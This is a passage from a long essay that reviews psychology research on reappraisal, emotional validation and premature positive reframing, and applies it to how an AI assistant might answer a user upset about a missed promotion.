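The evidence from daily life doesn't support the idea that people should distract themselves when they are very upset and reappraise when they are calmer. In *Strategy-situation fit as currently operationalized in daily life may not explain variance*, Wenzel and Rowland reanalysed twelve datasets with 161,513 reports from 1,511 people, mostly psychology students, of how they were feeling. People who followed this pattern had no better moods and no fewer depressive symptoms than people who didn't. Wenzel and Rowland (2025), in *Strategy-Situation Fit of Proactive Emotion Regulation and the Role of Personality*, also mention a study in which distraction worked better against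 intense stressors than mild ones, while the effect of reappraisal did not depend on intensity.

The mismatch may arise because a laboratory picture disappears after a few seconds, so nobody loses anything by ignoring it, whereas the user has to go back to the same office on Monday. Strong emotion probably makes reappraisal harder, so a clever reframe is unlikely to help much on the evening of the refusal. But that doesn't mean the user should avoid thinking about the promotion until they feel calm.

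### Whether the person can change the situation

Ford and Troy also object that feeling better isn't always useful. Fear keeps people away from danger, and anger can push them to contest unfair treatment. If reappraisal removes the feeling, it may also remove the motivation to act. This suggests that reappraisal should be most helpful when a person can't change the problem and may do harm when they can.

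Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*, studied 170 people who had recently been through a stressful event. The participants answered an online survey about their stress and depression. About a week later, they watched a neutral film clip and then three sad ones in a laboratory, and the researchers measured how much they could reduce their sadness by thinking about the clips more positively. People who were better at reducing their sadness this way were less depressed if their stress was uncontrollable, but more depressed if it was controllable.

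Troy, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*, gives trouble at work because of poor performance as an example of a controllable problem. She says that making the situation seem less bad might leave a person less inclined to change it. Her example of an uncontrollable problem is a loved one's illness.

The result only partly supports the explanation. Troy and colleagues measured how well people could reappraise sad films, and as Haines and colleagues point out, being good at this doesn't mean someone does it more often in everyday life. The study was also correlational, so it can't show that skilled reappraisers became depressed because they left their problems alone.

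Haines and colleagues therefore studied reappraisal in daily life. Seventy-four people aged 18 to 32 answered questions on their phones about ten times a day for a week. Each time, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they had reappraised and how much control they had over what happened. People with fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress tended to reappraise more when they had less control. Reappraising more often was not reliably linked to well-being.

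The differences were tiny, though. When a situation felt one standard deviation more controllable than usual, people low in depression reappraised about 1.3 points less on the 100-point scale, and people high in depression reappraised about 1.0 point more. A gap that small probably doesn't make much difference to anyone's mental health, although it could be a sign of something that does.

The finding then failed to replicate. In *Preregistered Direct Replication and Extension of "The Wisdom to Know the Difference"*, Willroth, Young and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with 285 American adults, almost four times the original number, and registered their plan in advance. They found no evidence that people who fit reappraisal to the situation in this way are better off, even after allowing for other factors that might have hidden the effect. Ford, Troy and Mauss were all on the team, so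 hostility to the idea can't explain the result.

Some smaller studies do support it. Wenzel, Rowland and colleagues (2020) found that controllability mattered for some strategies in students' daily lives. Leslie-Miller, Joormann and Quinn (2024), in *Coping Flexibility*, analysed 409 diary entries in which 75 students described the most stressful event of each day. When an event was very stressful and the student had little control over it, more emotion-focused coping went with a less depressed mood that day. The relationship reversed only when control was very high, two standard deviations above the student's own average. The study's measure of coping combined positive reframing with humour, acceptance, religion and emotional support, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to reframing. The students also reported their mood and coping on the same evening, and a bad mood could have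 affected how they coped.

Willroth and colleagues ran the best test of the daily-life claim, and their results did not support it. This doesn't directly overturn the 2013 result, because that study compared people's skill at reappraisal, while Willroth and colleagues tracked when each person reappraised. But it means that controllability is a plausible consideration in deciding when to reappraise, not an established rule.

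### Feeling better and doing less

A more direct test of the worry is whether people who reappraise actually do less. Some of the clearest evidence comes from economic games. *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which players received take-it-or-leave-it offers for dividing up resources. Players who were asked to reappraise accepted more unfair offers. In a related game, people who reappraised while making the offers made more unfair ones, apparently because they felt less guilty. Ford and Troy mention another experiment in which people who reappraised their fear made riskier decisions. These games are artificial, but they show that reappraisal can change behaviour as well as mood.

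Ford, Feinberg and colleagues studied six samples totalling 1,552 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016. Among 140 students, those who had reappraised more since the election had done less protesting, donating and volunteering (standardised coefficient −.27). Among 222 online workers, the more people had reappraised, the less political action they planned (−.15). About two months later, 145 of the workers reported what they had done. The link was weaker (−.09) and no longer significant in the standard analysis, though it was significant under a method better suited to the uneven data.

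People who care less about politics may find it easier both to calm down and to take no political action, so the researchers also ran two experiments, with 305 and 295 people. They randomly assigned some participants to reappraise a news clip about Donald Trump's first hundred days in office, and gave them sample thoughts, such as that it would look like a blip in twenty years. The others watched the clip without trying to control their feelings. Reappraisal reduced negative emotion, from 4.22 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. It did not reduce the political action people intended to take, and the reappraisal group's average was slightly, but not significantly, higher in both experiments.

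Ford, Feinberg and colleagues still think reappraisal made people less motivated to act, because it reduced negative emotion and people with less negative emotion intended to do less. They suggest that something else offset this effect. Perhaps some people disliked the instruction to reappraise and became more determined to act. This could be true, but they didn't measure it. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that telling people to reappraise makes them politically passive.

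Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern during COVID-19. They followed 1,241 Americans for three months from late February 2020. People who were better at reappraising the outbreak were less afraid of it. Lower fear was associated with better mental health, but also with fewer precautions, such as wearing a mask and social distancing.

This effect was small. In the simpler of the study's analyses, each extra point of success at reappraisal (on a scale of 0 to 6) was associated, through lower fear, with 0.04 points less precaution (on a scale of 0 to 4) in one sample and 0.08 points less in the other. Apart from its effect on fear, reappraisal was associated with slightly more precaution, though in one sample this link was too weak to distinguish from zero. This offset much of the reduction, leaving an overall difference of only about 0.02 points in each sample. The study was observational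 because it would have been unethical to make people less careful during a pandemic.

Smith and colleagues also found that successful reappraisal was associated with more gratitude, closeness and inspiration, and that these feelings were not associated with fewer precautions in any of the analyses. This makes sense because someone can be grateful to their neighbours without believing that the virus is harmless. If reappraisal does make people less likely to act, the effect should come mainly from reappraisals that make the problem look smaller.

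### If the user can appeal

Suppose the company lets staff appeal against a promotion decision within ten working days. The user's anger might be useful, because it could get them to read the appeals policy and collect evidence from two years of work. If they decide on the first evening that it just wasn't meant to be, they may feel better and let the deadline pass. If the decision is final, there is no appeal to miss, and the same thought may make the next few weeks easier.

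The type of reappraisal also matters. A user who thinks "My team really wanted me to get this" is comforted and still has every reason to appeal, but thinking "It wasn't much of a job anyway" removes the main reason. Even when the decision is final, the user may still be able to ask for feedback and apply again. They could accept this refusal while being frank about what went wrong.

Feeling better could also help the user to appeal, since someone too ashamed to talk to the personnel department may need to feel less foolish first. In *The Hidden Cost of Control*, a preprint about students whose parents had divorced, instructed reappraisal during sad film clips improved performance on a test of self-control soon afterwards. Such composure would help the user write a sober appeal. But students who habitually relied on reappraisal still tended to be upset by an unexpected reminder of divorce,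 whereas among students who habitually accepted their feelings, those whose parents had divorced longer ago felt little or no distress. Students who were more hurt to begin with may have reappraised more, so this doesn't prove that the habit prolongs distress, but it is a reason not to treat short-term composure as recovery.

Ford and Troy discuss a kind of case where controllability alone is a poor guide to whether reappraisal will help. Suppose the user believes the panel turned them down because of their race, and they can't appeal. The usual argument implies that they should reappraise, since they can't change the decision. Yet in a study of Latino people, those who faced more racial oppression had worse psychological health if they reappraised more. Ford and Troy speculate that people want to keep some unpleasant emotions, such as anger at injustice, because these reflect their values,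 and that losing them can feel inauthentic. Nobody had tested this directly when the paper was written.

The invented message doesn't mention an appeal, so an assistant would have to ask whether one is possible. The case for asking holds however the dispute about controllability is resolved, because missing an appeal deadline is a loss regardless of how reappraisal affects people's motivation.

### Doing it oneself and hearing it from someone else

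In all these studies the participants did the reappraising, some on their own initiative and others because a researcher told them to. The election experiments came closest to what an assistant does, since the researchers supplied some of the thoughts. But those participants were preparing to watch a news clip. They hadn't just told someone about a personal disappointment and been given a more positive interpretation of it.

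A reframe from an assistant might work better than the user's own attempt because the user doesn't have to think of it, which could help people who are bad at reappraisal. But the user still has to believe it, and an assistant that has read three sentences about their life may not come up with anything convincing. The effect on action is just as uncertain. A user who accepts "this could be the best thing for your career" might not bother to appeal, while one who rejects it is no less likely to appeal and may be more determined to. In a study closer to this situation, Shu (2021) had strangers write to people who were anxious or sad, and compared help with changing the situation to help with seeing it differently.

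## Validation, invalidation and the pressure to feel better

When someone else offers a brighter interpretation, the user also learns how that listener took the feeling they had just admitted. "This could turn out to be the best thing for your career!" can come across as "you shouldn't be upset", even if the listener didn't mean it that way. Psychologists have tested how people react when a listener accepts or dismisses their feelings, and have asked grieving and ill people which attempts at comfort hurt them.

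### Accepting a feeling without accepting the story

Invalidation means conveying to people that they are wrong about their own experience. Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *The who and what of validation*, take this definition from Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people whose emotions are intense and hard to control. Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, in *The Power of Invalidating Communication* (2016), stress that a listener who understands someone must also show it to validate them. Even well-meant reassurance can leave a patient feeling that nobody took the problem seriously.

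Clinicians apply "invalidation" to thoughts, wishes and actions as well as feelings. That usage is too broad for judging an assistant, because correcting a user's factual mistake could count as invalidation. A more useful definition is conveying that a feeling is wrong, excessive or unimportant. Endorsement concerns the person's account of events rather than the feeling.

Suppose the user who missed the promotion sends a second message: "My boss must have told the panel I'm lazy. I'm furious." The message contains a feeling and an accusation, and the assistant can treat them differently. The replies below are invented.

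| Reply | The anger | The accusation |
|---|---|---|
| "Anyone would be furious if they thought that. What makes you think he said it?" | Validates | Leaves open |
| "What a snake. Of course you're furious." | Validates | Endorses |
| "He probably did say it, but it's only a job. No need to get worked up." | Invalidates | Endorses |
| "I'm sure he said nothing of the kind, so there's no reason to be angry." | Invalidates | Rejects |

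An assistant can take a user's anger at their boss seriously without knowing anything about the boss, and it can belittle that anger even if it agrees with everything the user believes about him or her. Doctors face a similar choice when they can't explain a symptom. In *When Doctors Dismiss Symptoms, Patients Suffer Lasting Harm*, Smith reports that the researcher Bontempo advises clinicians to validate patients' experiences whether or not they can make a diagnosis. A doctor can accept that someone is in pain without agreeing that mould in their flat is causing it.

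The line between validating a feeling and agreeing about the situation is sometimes less clear. *Shared Reality Can Reduce Stressor Reactivity* (Goldring, Pinelli and colleagues, 2022) found that people who faced a stressor with someone else reacted to it less when the other person agreed that it was stressful. That is agreement about the situation as well as the feeling. An assistant that wrote "two years and then a no is hard" would be doing something similar, but the statement is safe to agree with because it blames nobody and doesn't guess at anyone's motives.

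People often call hasty cheerfulness "toxic positivity". The phrase appeared in Jack Halberstam's 2011 book *The Queer Art of Failure* and is now a popular name for the attitude, or social norm, that people should stay upbeat however bad things are. Invalidation is a property of a particular reply, and the reply doesn't have to be positive. A gruff colleague who tells the user "nobody died, get over it" is invalidating them without being cheerful. An office where everyone is relentlessly upbeat may make the user hide their disappointment before anybody can reply to it. A user who asks for a pep talk and gets one has experienced neither toxic positivity nor invalidation.

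### Experiments on validation

In the best-known experiment, Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011) gave students a stressful mental arithmetic task and randomly assigned each one to receive validating or invalidating comments on how they felt about it. Seventy students took part, according to Erikson's (2011) dissertation from Fruzzetti's laboratory, *Evaluating the Effect of Interpersonal Responding on Emotional Sensitivity and Reactivity*. The researchers measured the students' heart rate, breathing and skin conductance (which rises when people sweat) and asked them how they felt.

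According to Kuo and colleagues, the invalidated students felt worse as the experiment went on, and their heart rate and skin conductance rose. In the validated group, heart rate fell, skin conductance rose less steeply and negative mood did not change significantly. Erikson, writing before the paper came out, describes a larger benefit, a reliable drop in arousal on both the physical measures and the students' own reports. If Kuo and colleagues describe the published results correctly, validation kept the students' mood from getting worse but didn't improve it.

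Erikson used the same method with 130 people who had varying degrees of borderline personality disorder features, such as unstable emotions and relationships. They had forty seconds for each of nine problems. After every third problem, they told the experimenter how they felt and got about two minutes of feedback. A frustrated person in the validated group might hear "Of course, it was designed to be frustrating", while one in the invalidated group might hear "There's no need to get upset." The two groups began with similar moods. After the last round, negative feeling averaged about 14.8 in the validated group and 19.7 in the invalidated group, on a questionnaire with a minimum score of 10. Even in the validated group, people with more borderline features had larger increases in negative feeling after the first round. Eighteen of the 65 people in the invalidated group suspected that the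 feedback was part of the experiment, compared with 5 of 65 in the validated group. The moods of people who suspected this did not differ significantly from those of people who didn't.

Both experiments compared validation only with invalidation, so either could have caused the difference. Greville-Harris and colleagues therefore added a group that got no feedback. They recruited 90 healthy young volunteers and gave them arithmetic tasks that nobody could finish in time. Two groups then described their feelings to an experimenter, who validated one group's feelings and invalidated the other's. The no-feedback group typed their feelings into an online form.

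Validation was little better than no reply, but the invalidated group felt less safe than either of the others (3.27 out of 4, against 3.83 with validation and 3.77 with no reply). Their heart rate and one other cardiac measure of stress were also worse than the other groups' as the tasks went on. Eight of the ten people who said they wouldn't take part again had been in the invalidated group. Invalidated volunteers also felt more negative than validated ones, but not significantly more than those who got no reply. Greville-Harris and colleagues conclude that avoiding invalidation may matter more than adding validation. This might not hold for people in real distress, because the study excluded anyone with a history of psychological disorder or more than mild anxiety or depression.

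This study gives reason to be cautious about satisfaction ratings. Volunteers who only filled in a form rated the experimenter 4.18 out of 5 for making them feel understood and accepted, although the experimenter had not responded to their feelings. Politeness probably explains part of that score.

Kuo and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. They had 126 students imagine a rejection, such as a mother's disappointment over bad marks, and rate a dozen emotions. A computer then identified each student's strongest emotion and showed a message for ten seconds that either 90% of other people had felt the same (meant to validate) or only 10% had (meant to invalidate). On a dial from 0 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), average ratings rose from 4.34 to 5.46 with the invalidating message but barely moved with the validating one, from 4.07 to 4.21.

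Kuo and colleagues suggest that the invalidating message came as a relief after the imagined rejection, or made the students curious. But the rejection had also ended for students who saw the validating message, so relief alone can't explain the difference. The messages may just have been too weak. Learning that few people share your feeling is not the same as hearing that you shouldn't have it, and some people may even like being unusual. Since a computer gave the feedback, the experiment is also a reason not to assume that people react to automated text as they do to a person. (An assistant's reply is much more like a person's than a percentage on a screen is, so the warning only goes so far.)

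Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* (2020) describes three experiments with real grievances, which are closer to a lost promotion than the arithmetic tasks and imagined rejections are. Across the experiments, 307 students spent five minutes thinking and writing about a time they had been intensely angry, then told an experimenter about it. Their stories included thefts, unfaithful partners and trouble with roommates. Some heard remarks like "Of course you'd be angry about that", and others heard ones like "Why would that make you so angry?"

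Positive feelings dropped in both groups while the students wrote, then recovered only in those whose anger the experimenter validated. In the two experiments that tracked overall mood, it returned to normal with validation and generally kept getting worse with invalidation. Negative emotions did not differ significantly between the groups, so there was no sign that validation made the students less angry. There was also no sign that it made them angrier, which is a common worry about telling angry people that their anger makes sense.

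Kuo and colleagues summarise two studies of pain that also support validation. In one, people who received validating responses when they talked about their pain worried less and felt more positive than people who received invalidating ones. In the other, nurses with low back pain became less frustrated and angry when an interviewer validated them, and more frustrated and angry when the interviewer did not.

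### Feeling pressure to be happy

None of these experiments tested the social norm people call toxic positivity. The largest study of it, *Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being* (Dejonckheere, Rhee et al., 2022), surveyed 7,443 people in 40 countries, mostly psychology students in their early twenties. Participants rated their agreement with statements about society pressing people to be happy, and with others about pressure not to feel depressed or anxious. They also reported their emotions over the past month, their life satisfaction and any symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress.

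People who felt more pressure were generally worse off. These are the average correlations within countries:

| Measure of well-being | Pressure to be happy | Pressure not to be depressed or anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of negative emotion | .27 | .31 |
| Symptoms of depression | .21 | .27 |
| Symptoms of anxiety | .22 | .23 |
| Symptoms of stress | .24 | .26 |
| Frequency of positive emotion | −.10 | −.23 |
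| Life satisfaction | −.05 | −.21 |

These are small to moderate correlations. A correlation of .27 means that pressure to be happy accounts for about 7% of the differences between people in how often they felt bad. The link with negative emotion was statistically significant in 36 of the 40 countries. People who felt more pressure to be happy were significantly less satisfied with their lives in only 10 countries. They were significantly more satisfied in 5, and there was no clear relationship in the other 25. Most of the links were stronger in countries with higher average happiness, perhaps because it is harder to be miserable when everyone else seems to be doing well.

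The survey questioned each person once, so it can't show whether the pressure made people unhappy. Someone who feels low most of the time has more reason to notice that society prefers cheerful people, and a critical family could produce both the low mood and the sense of pressure. Dejonckheere and colleagues also ran the analysis in reverse, using well-being to predict felt pressure, and reached the same conclusions.

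Some earlier studies are better at separating cause from effect. In a 2017 study of daily life, Dejonckheere and others found that when people felt more social pressure not to feel bad, their depressive symptoms tended to increase afterwards. The pressure came first, but something else in the person's life could still have caused both. In several experiments, people who read made-up articles praising happiness, or were otherwise told how important it was, then enjoyed pleasant events less, dwelt more on negative emotions and felt lonelier. Articles about the social drawbacks of negative emotions made bad feelings stronger and longer-lasting. These experiments show that pressure to be happy can make people feel worse, at least for a while, but not that it causes lasting depression. A single cheerful reply from an assistant also puts much less pressure on someone than a whole society's expectations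 do.

### What grieving and ill people found hurtful

Lehman, Ellard and Wortman, in *Social Support for the Bereaved* (1986), asked 94 bereaved people which attempts to support them had helped and which hadn't. The unhelpful things they mentioned most often were advice and encouragement to recover, and the most common helpful ones were contact with someone in a similar position and a chance to express their feelings. Lehman and colleagues also asked 100 other people what they would say to someone in mourning, and most of the answers were of the helpful kind. So most people seem to know what to say, at least when they aren't with someone who is grieving.

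People in more recent studies made similar complaints. *Support needs, support use and perceived helpfulness of support* followed people bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants described friends and relatives who offered platitudes or unwanted advice, or tried to distract them instead of listening. Some sensed that others expected them to be over it, and felt unable to bring up the death again. In two of the surveys, such complaints were more common among people with signs of prolonged grief disorder, which is severe grief that lasts unusually long. Poor support may prolong grief, or people with severe grief may get poor support more often, or mind it more.

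One example in *Consoling the Bereaved* is telling parents who had lost a child, "You can have another baby." Parents found this positive reframing hurtful, even though it may well have been true. They also minded when people crossed the street to avoid them or never mentioned the child, so saying nothing isn't a safe alternative.

Bereaved people differ in whether they welcome cheerfulness. *Grief reaction, depression, anxiety, and coping of relatives after palliative patients' death*, a study from Thailand, quotes one relative who felt angry when people said "cheer up!" and would have preferred a hug and an "Are you OK?" Another was grateful to relatives who took her mind off the loss with films and grandchildren and talked only about good things. In *Support needs of Australians bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 66.7% of participants found family and friends the most helpful support,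 though 23.9% also named them as unhelpful, partly because of platitudes and pressure to move on. Many people evidently put up with some clumsy remarks from those who also cook, visit and remember the anniversary, but an assistant can't make up for a bad reply in those ways.

Researchers have also turned such complaints into questionnaires. The Unsupportive Social Interactions Inventory, published by Ingram and colleagues in 2001, scores distancing, bumbling, minimising and blaming separately. Minimising covers both forced optimism and playing down the person's worries, so researchers can't tell from a high score which of the two caused the harm.

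The largest collection of evidence on illness is *Ignored, dismissed, and minimized* (2025), a review of 151 qualitative reports on 11,307 people with conditions that doctors find hard to diagnose, such as endometriosis, fibromyalgia and long COVID. Patients whose symptoms had been dismissed described shame, suicidal thoughts, fear and avoidance of medical care, and late diagnoses. These are patients' own accounts, so they can't be used to estimate how often dismissal has these effects. The avoidance fits Greville-Harris and colleagues' finding that invalidated volunteers were less willing to come back. If users react to an assistant in the same way, some may stop mentioning their troubles to it, and the developer might mistake their silence for recovery.

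### When sympathetic talk keeps a problem going

Sympathetic listening can also go wrong. In a 2002 paper, the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term "co-rumination" for excessive discussion of problems between friends. The friends go over the same trouble repeatedly, encourage each other to continue, speculate about causes and consequences, and dwell on how bad it feels. In Rose's survey of 608 children and adolescents, those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls co-ruminated more than boys.

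Rose and two colleagues then followed 813 young people over six months, which gives a better idea of what came first. Girls who co-ruminated more grew closer to their friends but also became more depressed and anxious. Boys who co-ruminated more also grew closer to their friends, without the rise in symptoms. Young people who were already depressed or anxious came to co-ruminate more, so co-rumination and distress probably increase each other. The study was observational, so this evidence is no stronger than the daily-life study of pressure not to feel bad.

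Co-rumination is different from validation. A friend who hears about the promotion and says "no wonder you're upset" is validating the user, which takes a few seconds. The two are co-ruminating if they spend every evening for a month working out what the boss must have said to the panel. Endorsement makes co-rumination easier, because each guess the friend accepts gives them something new to be upset about.

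Erikson describes a related mistake that therapists call "fragilizing", which means giving warm support to behaviour that harms the person. She counts it as invalidation despite the kind intention. If a user stops going to work because they can't face their colleagues, an assistant that calls this self-care treats them as too fragile to cope. It could instead say that dreading the office makes sense and ask how they might get through Monday.

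Friends get bored or need to sleep, which limits how long they can go over the same grievance. An assistant will answer at any hour, for as long as the user keeps writing. It also has no troubles of its own to share, so these conversations would be more one-sided than the ones Rose studied, and her results may not carry over.

### Immediate and lasting harm

In experiments, people felt worse after someone openly dismissed their feelings than after someone validated them. In some experiments they were also more physically tense, and in one they felt less safe and were less willing to return. The harm from dismissal is better established than the benefit of validation, because in the only experiment that included a group who got no reply, people whose feelings were validated did hardly any better than that group. All these effects appeared within a single session.

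The evidence for lasting harm is only correlational. Schreiber, Chamberlain and Veilleux (2020), in *Perceived Emotion Invalidation As a Unique Predictor of Psychological Distress*, found that people who felt others invalidated their emotions were more depressed and anxious, even after accounting for traits such as general negative mood. Schreiber and Veilleux (2022), in *Perceived Invalidation of Emotion Predicts Experiences of Negative Affect, Stress, and Invalidation*, found that such people also had more stress and negative feeling in daily life. Across 133 studies, *Distinct parental emotion socialization strategies* found a correlation of .199 between parents' unsupportive responses to emotions and children's internalising problems, such as anxiety and depression. Depressed people may be quicker to feel dismissed, and anxious children may wear out their parents' patience, so some of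 the causation probably runs the other way.

The cheerful reply to the missed promotion skips over the feeling without openly dismissing it. The nearest equivalent in the experiments is the group that typed their feelings into a form and got no response. They did about as well as the people who got validation, which is some reason to think that "This could turn out to be the best thing for your career!" does less harm than "you shouldn't be upset". But someone who tells an assistant that they feel like a fool expects a reply, unlike someone filling in a form.

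## Reframes offered by someone else, and what makes one premature

A reply to bad news can comfort the person, offer a more positive interpretation, do both or do neither. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, compared all four by having people talk to someone close to them just after watching an upsetting film. Comfort brought the pair closer, but only the more positive interpretation left viewers less upset when they saw the film again two days later. This complicates the view that assistants should hold back positive interpretations, and it means that a reframe offered early is not necessarily premature.

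### Comfort and reframing after a film

The 89 viewers were about 20 years old on average. Each came with a psychology student who was a close friend (69%), a partner (21%) or a sibling (10%). The film lasted nine and a half minutes and showed cruelty to animals at livestock markets, Nazi concentration camps, and teenage girls whom adults had forced into prostitution. While the viewer watched it, the student read instructions on how to respond. The two then talked alone for five to ten minutes.

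Every listener asked the same questions, such as which part was the most shocking. Nils and Rimé told half the listeners to show empathy and the other half to stay emotionally neutral. Within each half, some offered a positive view of the film and the others gave no opinion. According to the instructions for those who offered a positive view, the pictures had contributed to tougher penalties for sex tourism in Thailand, the closure of the cattle markets and the trial of 80 Nazis at Nuremberg. These listeners could also point out that human beings develop vaccines and help the homeless.

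Two days later, 81 of the viewers came back and watched the film again. These are the averages for each group:

| Listener | Upset just after the talk (1–10) | Upset after second viewing (1–10) | Closeness just after the talk (1–7) | Benefit of the talk, rated two days later (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic, reframed | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Empathic, no opinion | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
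| Neutral, reframed | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
| Neutral, no opinion | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

After the second viewing, the two reframing groups together scored 5.70 for upset, against 7.08 for everyone else. The gap was about 0.6 standard deviations, though with 81 people the true figure could be much smaller or larger. The reframing groups also reported less negative emotion and thought better of human nature.

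Viewers with an empathic listener, by contrast, felt closer to that person and less lonely than viewers with a neutral one, but they were also more upset straight after the talk (7.01 against 6.23). Two days later, neither the closeness nor the extra upset was detectable. They still tended to rate the conversation as more beneficial, though the difference was not statistically significant. Two of the three questions behind that rating asked whether the talk had changed their perspective and reduced their negative feelings, although empathy had not had either effect.

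People felt no less close to listeners who reframed. Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues (2019) write in *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion* that reframing made people lonelier, but in the 2012 figures loneliness was practically the same with and without it.

Nobody measured how upset the viewers were before they talked, so the experiment shows a difference between groups, not a drop in each person's distress. "Recovery" here means only being less upset by the same film the second time.

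A 2004 experiment by Lepore and colleagues, which Nils and Rimé cite, supports the same conclusion. Women students in the United States and Spain watched a dramatised rape on two separate days. After the first viewing, some said nothing, some talked alone, some talked to a listener who validated their reactions, and some talked to a listener who challenged their view of the film and suggested a more hopeful view. Only the women whose listener challenged their view recovered better than those who had said nothing. However, an earlier experiment from the same laboratory found that simply talking lowered stress at the second viewing.

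### A written reply from a stranger

*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) probably comes closest to an assistant's situation, because participants got messages on a screen, not from a close friend in the same room. In the experiment, 115 people, mostly students, wrote for fifteen minutes about a stressful event in their lives. Some wrote about their deepest emotions, and others about what the event had taught them and how they had coped. Each then got either a short message, supposedly from another participant, or no message. Batenburg and Das had prepared the messages in advance, so everyone in a group got the same one regardless of what that person had disclosed.

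The comforting message said that the experience must have been intense and that the sender had been through something similar. The reframing message praised how the writer had handled the situation and said it was important to learn from such experiences. Among people who had written about their emotions, negative feeling averaged 1.64 out of 5 after the reframing message, 2.35 after the comforting one and 2.19 after no message, so the comforting message was no better than none. Among people who had already reappraised somewhat on their own, the messages made no difference.

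People felt better after receiving a canned silver lining from a stranger who knew nothing about their lives, and they rated it just as supportive as the comforting message.

This result calls for caution. Only 54 people wrote about their emotions, divided between three conditions, and the result became borderline once Batenburg and Das controlled for how serious the events were. They tested only one message of each kind, and the reframing message opened with admiration, so praise may explain part of the effect. About two thirds of the events had happened roughly a year or more earlier. Batenburg and Das also measured feelings only right after the message, so they can't say whether anyone recovered.

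### Which reply people want

People are less keen on a more positive view when they imagine hearing one. In *Sense or sensibility?* (2017), Pauw, Sauter and colleagues asked 276 people to imagine phoning a friend about something sad, worrying, infuriating or regrettable, or about a generally bad day. Everyone rated four possible replies, which offered comfort, a more positive view, or both in either order. A second study used new situations with 187 people.

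Replies that offered only a positive view came last in both studies, 0.44 standard deviations behind comfort alone in the first and 0.31 in the second. Most of this gap came from the stories about sadness and anger. In one of the sad stories, a friend had died of leukaemia, and the positive reply was that she was no longer in pain. But people who imagined finding an odd birthmark that might be cancer preferred replies that included another way of seeing it over replies that only comforted them. For regret, the second study found no preference.

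Pauw and colleagues suggest that sad and angry people are certain about what happened, whereas worried and regretful people have more doubt and so are more open to a new perspective. They didn't test this explanation directly. It also doesn't clearly predict whether the user who missed the promotion would welcome a reframe, because the loss is certain but "I feel like a fool" is closer to regret.

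The same studies provide only weak support for the common advice to comfort first and reframe afterwards. In the first study, people preferred that order by 0.23 standard deviations, but the preference came entirely from the story about a bad day. The second study left that story out and found no effect of order.

If preferences vary this much, it would help to know what someone wants, but the experiments in *I hear you (not)* (2018) suggest that listeners can't tell. In the first, 187 people told an imaginary friend on camera about a worry. Those seeking comfort expressed more emotion, and those seeking another point of view said more about how they saw the situation. Listeners in the next two experiments did not notice the difference and mostly assumed that the speaker wanted comfort.

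The recipient's self-esteem also matters. Denise Marigold and colleagues published six studies in 2014 that compared positive reframing with validation. The New York Times' *When Negativity Is What We Need* gives "at least you learned something" as an example of reframing and "that really sucks" as an example of validation. According to Medical Xpress' *Not everyone wants cheering up, new study suggests* (2014), Marigold's team found no evidence that reframing helped people with low self-esteem, who usually preferred validation. Friends who tried to cheer them up often thought the conversation had gone badly, and these friends felt worse about themselves. io9's *Stop Telling People To 'Cheer Up'* reports that people with high self-esteem tended to respond well to either kind of support.

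Marigold's explanation is that people with low self-esteem want those close to them to see them as they see themselves, so they take encouragement as a sign that the other person hasn't understood. Some of her studies used real conversations, so the dislike doesn't occur only when people imagine a situation. In one study, friends offered positive reframing to people with low self-esteem as often as to anyone else. An assistant would be in a worse position than these friends, because it can't tell from one message whether "I feel like a fool" reflects lasting low self-esteem or one bad evening.

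People describing racism dislike reframing most. In *Responsive Social Support to Disclosures of Racial Discrimination*, Caceros, Campos-Ordóñez and colleagues (2025) asked 430 Canadian students of colour to recall an experience of racism and imagine telling someone about it. The students rated validation about 5.8 out of 7 for helpfulness and reframing about 2.4. In a second study, 651 students imagined a friend responding in one of these ways, and those who imagined reframing felt worse and expected to brood more.

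The comparison put reframing at a disadvantage, though. Even in the gentler version, the friend might "downplay any negative feelings you have" or point out that things could have been worse. Such a reply is invalidating as well as positive. Caceros and colleagues cite experiments in which people benefited from reinterpreting their own experiences of discrimination without minimising them.

### What makes a reframe premature

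A positive reframe is premature if someone offers it before acknowledging the feeling, before knowing enough facts to support it, or before the other person is able and willing to use it. Any one of these is enough, regardless of how much time has passed. A colleague who sat on the promotion panel might have a sound reframe within a minute, while an acquaintance who knows nothing about the decision could still be too early after a month.

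Acknowledging the feeling needn't take long. "Two years is a long time to work towards something and then hear no" would do.

What a reframe claims determines how many facts the assistant needs. "Working at one thing for two years takes persistence" relies only on what the user wrote, but "Now you know what to work on" is true only if somebody gave them feedback. The opening example's tentative reply, that a refusal sometimes comes down to budget or timing, is a borderline case. The assistant didn't know whether this was true, but it said so and asked whether the suggestion fitted. A possibility needs less support than an assertion, so the reply seems acceptable, though it would be a poor one for somebody who had just been told that their work wasn't good enough.

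Readiness is the hardest to judge. In *The Social Sharing of Emotions in Interpersonal and in Collective Situations*, Rimé, Paez and colleagues argue that soon after an emotional event, people hold on to the goal they have just lost and to their first reading of what happened, and don't feel ready to change either. They also do most of their talking about the event during this period. If a user asks "Was it me, or is there another explanation?", that is a fairly good sign they are ready. Without such a sign, the assistant has to ask or guess.

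A reframe can also be forced, false or unwanted, and these faults are easy to confuse with bad timing. One way to separate them is to ask whether waiting would help.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example after the missed promotion | Would waiting fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature | It comes before acknowledgement, facts or readiness | "Now you can aim for something better!" as the first line of the reply | Yes, if the assistant spends the time listening and asking |
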